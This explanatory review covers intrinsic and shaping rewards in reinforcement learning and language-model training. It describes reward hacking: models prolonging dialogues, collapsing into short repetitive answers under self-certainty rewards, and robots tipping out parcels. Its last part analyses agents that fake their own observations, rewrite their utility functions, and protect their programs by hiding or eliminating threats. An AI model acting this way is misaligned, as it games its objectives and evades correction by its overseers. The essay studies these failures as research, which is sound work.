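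Empowerment favours play because the buttons let the agent choose which of two digits appears. This choice gives 1 bit of empowerment whenever it is the display's turn. When the display is off, the buttons have no effect and empowerment is zero. The agent receives reward for keeping the ability to change the digit, although changing it gives it no information.

Information gain favours inspection as long as the agent discounts later rewards. If the alarm was equally likely to ring at some point or never, inspecting earns 1 bit immediately. An agent that plays gets information only gradually, as the silence makes it increasingly confident that the alarm will never ring. Without discounting, both choices earn an expected 2 bits in total, although an agent that plays will be confidently wrong if the alarm is set to ring very late.

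The tie requires infinitely many possible delays. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, the better explorer always has the higher total information gain, even without discounting. The same holds for some infinite sets of worlds.

Some rewards for changing beliefs work less well than information gain because they can lead an agent to choose to learn less. For example, an agent may have a choice between learning four unknown bits at once and learning only three of them, one at a time. With information gain, the reward is 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, it is 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second, so the agent chooses the second. The second reward is larger because the several small changes add up to more than the one big change.

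These results concern ideal agents that maximise each reward exactly and start with a complete list of possible worlds, which a real robot would not have. The researchers also designed the alarm to expose the difference, so the results don't indicate how often curiosity goes wrong in practice. But a better learning algorithm would not fix these rewards, since the agents that choose play are already optimal.

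### Curiosity in language-model training

Language models have a similar exploration problem. In a common form of training, a model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model becomes more likely to write solutions like the correct ones. Models trained this way often settle too early on one way of solving problems.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, gave a model a bonus for solutions that it found surprising itself. The bonus B is the average of −log π over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the solution, where π is the probability the model gave to each token. Nonsense is surprising too, so the researchers capped the bonus:

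total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the reward for correctness, ω is the weight of the bonus, α adjusts its scale, and κ sets the cap. With ω = 1 and κ = 4, a wrong answer that scores −1 gets a bonus of at most 0.25, so it always loses at least 0.75 points.

With this bonus, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, rose from 48.2% to 50.6% on four sets of maths problems. It gained 2.5 points on each of the two hardest sets, which came from the AIME competition. Under ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the bonus, confident mistakes earned less reward than hesitant ones, and the model remained more confident in its right answers.

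The gain depended on phasing out the curiosity bonus. When the bonus's weight stayed constant, the average score was 48.2%, the same as without the bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then removed the bonus abruptly. The designers had to schedule this removal because the bonus did not fade by itself.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, rewarded a model for learning about the person it was talking to. The model taught simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and some hands-on activities. After each turn, a second model estimated the probability of each preference, and the teaching model's reward was the increase in the probability of the correct one. A language model judge rated its lessons as better personalised than an ordinary model's in 75% of comparisons, but preferred the ordinary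 model's conversations for overall quality in about 60%. A version that used the logarithm of the probability beat the ordinary model in 74% of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5% on quality.

Such a reward can easily go wrong. One variant rewarded the teacher at every turn for the estimate's accuracy instead of its improvement. If the estimate rises from 50% to 90% and stays there, the improvement reward gives the teacher 0.4 once, while the accuracy reward gives it 0.4 on every turn until the lesson ends. Models trained on the accuracy reward learned to prolong their conversations.

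The other variant rewarded certainty, whether or not the estimate was right. In one conversation, a student asked for stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues think the teacher had learned to make the student look like one particular type, which is easier than finding out which type the student is.

### Training on self-confidence

Several groups have gone further and trained models with their own confidence as the only reward. This is almost the opposite of curiosity, since it rewards low surprise. The method is attractive because checking answers is expensive, and a model's confident answers are more often right than its less confident ones.

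One such reward, self-certainty, is the average over an answer's tokens of

D(U ‖ π)

where π is the model's probability distribution for the next token, U is a distribution that treats all tokens as equally likely, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two differ. The reward is high when the model strongly favours a few tokens. Another method, majority voting, has the model answer a question many times and rewards whichever answer is most common.

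He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all these rewards essentially strengthen the preferences the model already has. If a model answers 12 in 60% of its attempts and 15 in the rest, majority voting pushes it towards always answering 12. This helps if 12 is correct, but eliminates the correct attempts if the answer is 15. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method. Only the timing of the fall differed, and it depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness.

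*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports how models' answers changed during such a fall. Within 100 training steps, the average answer from models rewarded for certainty shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while a comparison model trained by a standard method still wrote about 5,300. Short answers scored higher for certainty however hard the problem was, so the models learned to produce them. The models rewarded for certainty also repeated themselves 17 to 30 times as much as at the start of training.

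Papers disagree on whether training on self-certainty is stable. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which introduced a training method called Intuitor, found that directly maximising self-certainty improved the model at first and then made it collapse. Training was stable when self-certainty was used only to rank a model's answers against one another. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that all three models it tested with Intuitor gained accuracy early on and then lost some of it as training continued. In two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising. Training in the earlier paper was probably stable because it ended soon enough or because of the particular models used.

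A model that ignores the question and repeats one token with a probability close to 1 has nearly the highest self-certainty possible. The best policy under this reward therefore abandons the task, and there is no task reward to counteract this. The early gains occur while being right is still one of the easier ways for the model to become more certain. After that, further training harms the model in the same way it harms the robot at the screen.

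He and colleagues found two ways to avoid the collapse. One was training on small datasets, which prevented it even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong. The other was basing rewards on a check of the model's answer, in tasks where checking is easier than solving. These rewards kept improving the model without a collapse, though the evidence is preliminary. The check depends on the answer itself, so the model can't pass it just by becoming more certain.

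## Adding an exploration reward without changing the goal

An extra reward can make neglecting the task an agent's best policy. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw this in an agent riding a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to circle its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. A designer can shrink the extra reward until the circling stops, but a smaller reward also helps the agent less. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of extra reward that never changes which policies are best, however large it is.

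### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the idea with a simplified bicycle on a row of four positions. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If each move to the right also earns a bonus of 3, going right and then back left earns −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. If the positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, moving right still adds 3 but moving left subtracts 3. The same loop now loses 2 points, as it would without any bonus.

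The result holds for every path, which one can see by adding up the extra rewards. Over n steps, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and, one step later, with a minus sign and the same discount. Everything cancels except the two ends:

total extra reward = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. If the task ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero, or the agent could gain by ending in a high-potential state. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every policy that starts from s₀, so it cannot affect which policy is best. A near-best policy also falls short of the best by the same amount as before.

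Suppose the hospital robot is in the depot, γ is 0.9, and a delivery from the corridor earns 10 points. The designer can encourage the robot to enter the corridor with either a plain bonus of 3 points each time it enters or a potential of 3 for the corridor and 0 elsewhere.

| Policy | Task reward only | With the plain bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Go back and forth between depot and corridor | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

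The robot never delivers with the plain bonus. With the potential, it gains 2.7 points for entering the corridor and loses 3 for going back a step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 2.7, so the two cancel.

Without the factor γ in the formula, the robot would earn 3 points on the way in and lose only 2.7 on the way out, for a net gain of 0.3 points per loop. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward lacks this factor, so unlike potential-based shaping, it can give an agent a goal of its own, which is to stay near the set points.

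*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, notes that one-time milestone bonuses avoid endless accumulation but can still change which path the agent prefers. If a milestone one step from the depot gives 3 points once, going there and back before delivering is worth 3 + 0.81 × 9 = 10.3 points, more than the 9 points for going straight to the ward.

The most helpful potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the example, that is 9 for the depot and 10 for the corridor. Each correct move then earns a total of 0, while waiting one step loses 0.9 points in the depot and 1 point in the corridor. The robot can therefore find the best policy by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the robot, but a rough estimate, such as one based on distance to the goal, can still speed up learning.

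Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for several learning algorithms, adding this reward has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's value estimates at the potential. The reward is in effect a first guess that the agent corrects through experience, so it can help only while the agent is still learning.

### Why curiosity rewards do not fit the theorem

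The original theorem assumes that the potential of each state is fixed before training, but a curiosity reward depends on the agent's history and changes as the agent learns. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko partly solved this problem in 2012 by proving that potentials may change over time, provided the agent gains and later loses the same amount for each state it passes through.

However, most curiosity rewards pay for how novel a state is, not for a change in potential. It is possible to write any reward as such a change. Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of all the curiosity rewards the agent will receive from step t on. The reward at step t is then

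Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

which has the required form if the potential is −Uₜ. But this potential depends on what the agent does next. The term that should be the same for every action is now the total future curiosity reward, so the agent still has a reason to chase it.

### Taking the bonus back

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) removes this leftover term. The agent receives its curiosity reward as usual until the last step of a run, when it loses a larger amount for each bonus it received. That amount is the bonus divided by γ once for every step since the agent received it.

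Suppose a run lasts three steps, γ is 0.9, and the agent receives bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two. On the last step it loses 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79 points. Discounted to the start of the run, the loss is worth 0.81 × 1.79 = 1.45, and the bonuses are worth the same amount, 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. If the agent lost only the 1.5 points it had received, without interest, it could reduce the discounted loss by delaying the end of the run.

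The best policy stays the same because a deduction will cancel any bonus still to come, and the agent can no longer change the deduction for bonuses it has already received. The proof requires that every run ends and that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes afterwards. Visit counts and random network distillation meet the second condition, but empowerment usually does not, because it depends on what the agent could do next.

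An exploration bonus that is always taken back later can still be useful because the agent takes time to learn that the bonus adds nothing overall. This delay can also mislead the agent. Exploration bonuses are nearly always positive and are taken back at the end of a run, so the agent may learn that the start is good and the end is bad, although the goal is usually at the end. To counter this, Forbes and colleagues subtract the average bonus from each bonus. They also tested generalised reward matching, a more general method that can take back each bonus after a fixed number of steps instead of at the end.

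They compared these versions in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 point. The bonus was 0.025 divided by the number of times the agent had visited a square in that run, and γ was 0.995. Near the goal, the agent loses about 0.005 points by waiting one step but gains 0.0125 by visiting a square a second time, so a plain bonus makes delay worthwhile. Each agent trained for 10 million steps.

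| Bonus | Steps of training needed | Average run length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned the task | 635 |
| Plain | 6.1 million | 62 |
| Taken back at the end | Never learned the task | 635 |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 1.3 million | 51 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 1.2 million | 38 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 5.9 million | 36 |
| Taken back after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.7 million | 38 |

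All the agents whose bonus was taken back had the same guarantee, but one never learned the task and another still took about 15 more steps than necessary. A delay of ten steps worked best overall, perhaps because it was long enough to encourage exploration and short enough not to mislead the agent. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so chance may explain the smaller differences.

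The researchers also tested a cliff walk where the agent did not need a bonus, and they kept the bonus from fading. An agent without a bonus found the 13-step route after about 500 runs. Plain random network distillation delayed learning until about run 4,000 and led to a slower route. Agents that lost each bonus one step later consistently found the best route.

The method works poorly in long tasks. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents whose bonuses were subtracted at the end of a run never scored a point. This happened because the deduction has to grow with the delay to offset discounting. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a run lasts 1,000 steps, a 1-point bonus at the start becomes a deduction of about 23,000 points at the end. Subtracting each bonus one step later avoids this,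 but agents trained that way still scored significantly less than agents with plain random network distillation.

### Rewarding what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues solve the problem differently, by making the potential depend on the agent's full history of observations, actions and rewards. They treat learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent's knowledge is part of its state. Discovering that a door is locked then moves the agent to a new state, just as walking through a door would.

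The value of such a state is what the agent's location would be worth if it knew only what it knew at the start, plus what its experience since then has added. Exploring an empty part of a maze adds value because the agent no longer needs to search there. Watching random pictures also lengthens the agent's history, but it doesn't help the agent earn reward. A good potential estimates one or both parts of this value.

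Over the agent's whole life, the extra rewards cancel as before, leaving only the potential of its initial knowledge. A potential of this kind therefore doesn't change the best way of learning. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that any other form of extra reward will change the best way of learning in some environment.

In practice, most training algorithms compare policies over a single run, not a lifetime. For a run of N steps that begins at step t, the extra reward is

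γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ) − φ(hₜ), with n = N

where φ is the potential and h is the history. A policy can still gain by ending the run with more knowledge. To limit this gain, Lidayan and colleagues require a potential that never falls and has a ceiling. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, after which no policy can gain much from it. The best policy for the combined reward is then almost as good at the task as the task's own best policy. The theorem does not give the time this takes.

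Suppose the potential is the number of corridors the robot has ever seen, out of 20, and γ is 0.9. When the robot enters its fifth corridor, it earns 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5 points. Once it has seen all 20, it loses 2 points on every step, whatever it does. The proof assumes that all runs are equally long, in which case this loss does not affect the robot's choices. But if the robot could end a run early, it would have a reason to do so. Lidayan and colleagues therefore add the extra rewards for the missing steps when a run ends early.

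The researchers tested the idea on the car that had learned to avoid its flag because of a bonus for distance from the valley floor. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed the reason to avoid the flag but did not help the car learn, probably because the car lost reward whenever it rolled backwards to gain speed. They then used the greatest distance the car had reached so far, which does not fall when the car rolls back. With this potential, the car learned to reach the flag sooner than it did without a bonus.

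The researchers also converted a prediction-error reward in a row of eight states, with a noisy television near the start and the task reward at the far end. The original curiosity reward kept the agent at the television. The replacement combined two potentials, one for unfamiliar states and one for the best accuracy the agent's predictive model had reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching random pictures can't keep improving that accuracy, and with the replacement the agent found the task reward sooner than with no bonus. The test favoured the replacement, however, because they chose the unfamiliar states by hand and placed them at the same end as the task reward.

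Lidayan and colleagues object that taking back a bonus at the end of a run treats the agent's knowledge as worthless from then on, even though the agent can still use it in the next run. But a designer can apply this method to an existing bonus almost automatically, while designing a potential function over the agent's knowledge takes some thought.

### Fading, constraining and separating the bonus

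A simpler approach is to gradually reduce the weight of the bonus to zero during training, so that the agent eventually learns from the task reward alone. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 61 Atari games and found that it outperformed a constant bonus. In Dai and colleagues' language-model experiments, the gain from the bonus also depended on phasing it out.

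Fading the bonus worked less well in Montezuma's Revenge, where Forbes and colleagues reduced it to zero by the middle of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The task reward in this game may be too rare to maintain what the agents had learned. A designer who sets a schedule in advance also has to guess when exploration will stop being useful. In the game Carnival, for example, Chen and colleagues' own agent improved suddenly near the end of training, just as it began to explore more.

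That agent adjusts the bonus automatically. Chen and colleagues train one policy on the task reward alone and another on both rewards, and require the mixed policy to earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy. They can't know that best score in advance, so they use the task-only policy they are training as a substitute. The mixed policy maximises

(1 + α) × task reward + curiosity reward

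and they update α by

α ← α − β × (task score of the mixed policy − task score of the task-only policy)

where β is the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.5, β is 0.01, and the mixed and task-only policies score 80 and 100, α rises to 0.7 and the task reward counts for more. If the mixed policy scores 110, α falls to 0.4 and curiosity counts for more.

Across the 61 games, this agent had a 65% chance of outscoring an agent without curiosity, compared with 49% for plain random network distillation, and a 59% chance of outscoring the agent with a fading bonus. It also did better than agents with constant bonuses that the researchers had tuned separately for several games. The gains were less consistent with a different curiosity reward. The method also doesn't guarantee good task performance, because if the task-only policy is poor, the mixed policy can meet the requirement while missing much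 of the available reward.

Another option is to train one policy to explore and a separate one to do the task. The exploring policy collects experience using both the task reward and the exploration bonus. The task policy learns from that experience using only the task reward, so the bonus can't change what it is trained to maximise. Chen and colleagues adapted a version by Lukas Schäfer and colleagues that also keeps the two policies similar. The table shows average scores relative to an agent trained without curiosity, in games where curiosity helps.

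| Method | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bonus | 385 | 86 to 757 |
| Constant bonus, task reward rescaled | 427 | 87 to 852 |
| Fading bonus | 384 | 84 to 753 |
| Constrained bonus | 436 | 109 to 875 |
| Separate policies | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

The intervals are too wide to distinguish the first four methods. The averages probably depend on a few games where an agent without curiosity scores almost nothing. The method with separate policies clearly did much worse. This may be because of the rule that keeps the policies similar, since it holds the exploring policy close to a task policy that has not yet found any reward. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this version than against separation in general.

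Forbes and colleagues propose a more selective correction. Their agent estimates future task reward and future curiosity reward separately, and changes the bonus only where it would reverse the task's ranking of actions. Suppose one action is worth 10 points of task reward and another 9.5, and only the second earns a bonus. If the bonus is 0.3, the first action is still better and the agent keeps the whole bonus. If the bonus is 2, the method cuts it to just under 0.5. Unlike the potential-based methods, this one allows some actions to earn more curiosity reward overall than others.

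The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. Estimates are poor early in training, so the researchers also tested a version that introduces the correction gradually. In Montezuma's Revenge, this version scored significantly higher than plain random network distillation (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). The evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, since it comes from one game and the researchers tested three versions.

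### Limits of the guarantees

All these guarantees concern the best policy, which an agent may never find. In DoorKey, one agent whose bonus carried a guarantee did no better than an agent with no bonus. A bad potential can even make learning harder. If a designer gives a dead end a very high potential, the robot may keep returning there until it learns that it loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in.

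Many agents store past experience and learn from it again later, which can also break the cancellation. Suppose the robot stores a step into the corridor when the corridor's potential is 3, and a step back to the depot after the potential has fallen to 1. The stored rewards are 2.7 and −1, so the loop appears to earn 2.7 − 0.9 = 1.8 points, though it should earn nothing. Recalculating the extra rewards from current potentials would fix this particular error. Bahrpeyma (2026) surveys changing reward signals in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and finds that existing theory offers limited guidance on how these signals interact with stored experience and with neural networks that estimate values.

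The task reward may be wrong even when the guarantee holds and the agent learns the best policy. If a tray sensor triggers the robot's reward, tipping the parcel out in the depot is worth 10 points and delivering it is worth 9. With potentials of 9 for the depot and 10 for the corridor, these values become 1 and 0. The potentials may lead the robot to learn delivery first, but tipping is still worth 1 point more, and a robot that keeps exploring will probably discover this.

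## Agents that can alter their own inputs or objectives

A robot that tips out its parcel to trigger the tray sensor is still acting on the world. It could earn the same reward with less effort by rewiring the sensor. A simple learning agent would have to discover this by chance, but a capable planner could work it out in advance. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which kinds of planner would choose to do so.

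### The delusion box

Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent. Such an agent considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives each a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run it, but it shows what behavior a goal produces when the agent pursuing it makes no mistakes.

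Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At every step the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The box applies the program to whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes the result. A robot could make a crude delusion box by taping a photograph over its camera.

The four agents they compare differ mainly in what they maximise.

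| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward from 0 to 1 that comes with each observation | Sets the reward to 1 and still sees everything else |
| Goal-seeking | A single point when its observations meet a set condition, halved for every step of delay | Shows itself the goal and stops seeing the world |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself something simple and stops seeing the world |
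| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it has ruled out by a future date, weighted by their probability | Does not keep using it |

Suppose the reward-seeking agent gives probability P to the existence of a box, and expects an average reward of r̄ per step if it behaves honestly. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

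P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent needs to be 67% sure that the box exists if r̄ is 0.5, and 83% sure if r̄ is 0.8. Doing well at the task delays the agent's cheating but does not prevent it, because the agent can become almost certain about the box by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence. Suppose a robot can fake the sight of a delivered parcel in one step, while a real delivery takes four. Faking is then worth P/2 and delivering is worth 1/16, so the robot fakes the delivery when P exceeds 1/8.

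### When the world can rewrite the agent

Nothing can harm these agents while they use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's program inside the world, where other things can read and change it. The agent can now die, meaning it can become something that no longer pursues its utility.

They compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which gets 1 point for every step on which its program is unchanged. In their simplified case, the reward-seeking agent can turn into only one other thing, a "simpleton" that always makes the same move and sets the box to show no reward. The reward-seeking agent's reward is then 1 while its program is intact and 0 afterwards, the same as the survival agent's utility, so the two agents behave identically. Unlike the agent that Liu and colleagues trained to survive, the reward-seeking agent was not given survival as a goal. Its original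 task no longer affects what it does.

A survival agent may also stop exploring. If it suspects that an action would delete its program for a step, it may never try that action again and so never learn that the action has become harmless.

The other agents have mixed incentives. The goal-seeking agent may look for a safe place before it starts to fake reaching its goal, which could mean hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The prediction-seeking agent has to watch the world to stay safe, but watching causes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from an intact program alone, but it also protects its program because it needs its intelligence to learn.

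Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results but do not fully prove them. The match with the survival agent also assumes an agent that already knows its environment, though they expect learning agents to eventually behave the same way.

### Why a knowledge-seeking agent keeps its senses honest

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows the content of any input it would create for itself.

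1. The agent values an observation only for the possible worlds it rules out.
2. An observation counts against a world only if that world made it less likely than other worlds did.
3. If the agent writes the observation itself, every world that contains a box predicts it equally well.
4. The observation therefore rules out none of those worlds.
5. Some honest observations would rule some of them out.
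6. The agent therefore learns more by leaving its senses alone.

Suppose a robot is looking for a trolley that is equally likely to be in any of four wards. If it looks in one ward, it has a 25% chance of gaining 2 bits of information by finding the trolley, and a 75% chance of gaining 0.42 bits by ruling that ward out. The average gain is 0.81 bits. If it instead programs its camera to show a trolley, it gains no information, because it sees the same image wherever the trolley is.

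The third step still allows the agent to experiment with the box. An agent that doubts whether the box works can learn something by trying it, so Ring and Orseau conclude only that the agent will not use the box consistently. The fifth step fails once the agent has nothing left to learn, since it then has no reason to observe the world or to deceive itself.

The first step is the weak one, because the 2011 agent does not quite satisfy it. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability it originally gave to its whole history of observations, so it seeks observations it considers improbable. These always rule out much of what the agent thought possible if the world is deterministic, but may rule out nothing if the world involves chance.

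### Random noise

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate the two reasons why an agent may find an observation e improbable:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e)

Here ξ(e) is the probability the agent gives to e, w(ν) is its belief in a possible world ν, and ν(e) is the chance of e in that world. The beliefs represent the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, and the chances represent noise that would remain even if it knew.

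The 2011 agent has the noisy-TV problem because noise alone can make an observation improbable. Orseau concedes in the interview that the agent may stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could call this self-delusion.

Noise also weakens the case against the delusion box. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the conclusion depends on what the box can produce. If the box's program can generate random observations, the 2011 agent can use it to supply its own noise.

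*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) solves the problem by rewarding information gain, the same quantity that favoured inspection in the alarm environment. A random picture then brings no reward, because it is equally likely in every possible world, and static from the box brings none for the same reason. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could not escape. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

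Aslanides and colleagues tested approximate versions of these agents in a 10-by-10 maze with a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. In one condition, the agents knew the layout and had to learn only where the dispenser was. Once they had found it, its rewards were the only random events left, so the agents that sought improbable observations stayed beside it. The information-gain agent left and explored slightly more. When the agents also had to learn the layout, the information-gain agent explored considerably more than the others, and in one run it had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440.

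### Knowledge instead of the designer's objective

In the same run, the information-gain agent came across the dispenser early and ignored it, although each payout was worth 100 points to the study's reward-seeking agents. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents this independence from reward as an advantage, since the agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world. It would be alarming in a hospital, where a knowledge-seeking robot might leave a parcel in the corridor to see who picks it up, or withhold a dose to find out what happens to the patient.

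Hibbard objects that knowledge-seeking agents have a very specialised utility function and are prone to harmful actions that nobody intended. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as designed. But it does so only if the designer wants only knowledge. The agent keeps its inputs accurate to satisfy its own curiosity, so any benefit to the patient is accidental.

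Adding some knowledge-seeking to an ordinary reward-seeking agent does not solve the delusion box problem. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent pursues reward, but switches to gathering information for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and this threshold shrinks over time. Between these periods it still seeks reward, so it would still use a delusion box, and its exploration may even help it find one.

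### Utility over a model of the world

Bill Hibbard proposed a way to give an agent a task and a reason to observe honestly. In Hibbard (2011), *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first uses its actions and observations to learn a model of the world, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history, q is the model it has learned, and z is one possible course of events in the world, including events the agent can't see. The agent weights the utility of each course of events by its probability. This makes precise Omohundro's suggestion that a chess robot should value games won in the world rather than the number in a register.

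In one of Hibbard's two examples, roughly described, an agent scores 1 point whenever it correctly guesses whether a lamp will be on at the next step. The lamp keeps its state for four steps, and then its state is set again at random. The agent can also override its view of the lamp and choose what it sees.

If the agent watches the lamp without altering its view, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, so it averages 0.875 points. If it overrides its view, it has to guess without seeing the lamp and averages 0.5. It therefore keeps watching. If its utility depended on what it saw, it could show itself a lit lamp, guess "on" every time and score 1.

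The agent avoids deceiving itself because it needs accurate beliefs to score well. In a deterministic world, it may eventually know enough to predict everything, and Hibbard notes that it then has no reason to keep observing. The same should be true of any agent whose observations can't affect what it does next. Neither agent would gain by deceiving itself, though, because a false picture would not improve the world in its model.

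A harder problem is that the designer has to define utility before the agent has learned its model. The designer writes a description, such as "the patient has the medicine", and the agent looks for something in the model that fits. It may find nothing, or it may match the description to "the tray is empty", in which case the robot would again tip out parcels. Hibbard accepts that the method will not work in arbitrary worlds, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions. He supports his claim about self-delusion with two small examples but does not prove it for agents in general.

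### Present and future utility

An agent like Hibbard's would lose its protection if it replaced its utility function with one that scored its observations. Omohundro argued that a rational agent would refuse to make this change, but Everitt and colleagues found that this holds only if the agent foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its current utility function.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program with a bug in its text interface. The program can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum, by typing a certain command instead of a move. Suppose it averages 0.6 points per step when it plays properly. After the change, it has no reason to choose good moves and averages 0.1 by the original utility function. If γ is 0.9 and the change takes effect at once, the three types of agent they define value the change as follows.

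| Agent | Judges the future by | Foresees the change in its play? | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The function it has now | No | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The function it has now | Yes | 6 | 1 |

Once the hedonistic agent has made the change, it may do anything. In the worst case, it acts only to keep itself running so that it continues to receive its perfect score.

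The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent's present policy is the best one by its original utility function. Installing a policy that would act worse after some possible observation would lower the expected value of its future, so the agent does not do so. Any policy it does install must therefore act equally well, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, so the designer does not have to penalise self-modification.

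Like Omohundro's argument, the guarantee covers only deliberate changes, and it assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change will do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee also fails for agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the world or discount the future wrongly. Self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially. For example, if each change reduced an agent's performance by 1%, 100 changes would leave it with 37% of its original performance. Self-modification can also gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned, a route to goal drift that Omohundro's argument seemed to rule out.

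### Rewriting a feeling of safety

An internal appraisal is also an input that an agent may be able to alter. Suppose a hospital corridor is slippery on one night in five, and a robot has a safety signal that reads 1 when the corridor is safe and 0 when it is slippery. Delivering through the corridor is worth 10 points on a safe night and −30 on a slippery one, because the robot falls. Taking a detour is always worth 7.

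If the designer rewards the robot for a high safety signal, it averages 0.8 points per night with an accurate signal and 1 point if it locks the signal at 1. This makes it equivalent to Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent with r̄ at 0.8, so it will lock the signal once it is 83% sure that it can, even though the corridor will be just as slippery as before.

A robot that values deliveries and uses the signal as evidence has the opposite incentive. With an accurate signal, it takes the corridor on safe nights and the detour on the others, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 points. If it locked the signal at one value, it could no longer tell the nights apart. The corridor would then average 2 points, so the robot would take the detour every night and earn 7. The accurate signal is therefore worth 2.4 points a night, which gives the robot a reason to repair it if it breaks. If the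 detour closes and the robot has to use the corridor whatever the signal reads, it no longer has this reason.

Some designs, like Prasad's, use an appraisal as both evidence and reward. If the robot earns φ points on top of its delivery points whenever the signal reads 1, it averages 9.4 + 0.8φ with an accurate signal and 7 + φ with one fixed at 1. It therefore has reason to tamper only when φ is above 12. A designer who wants to reward the appraisal should keep that reward small compared with the value of the information.

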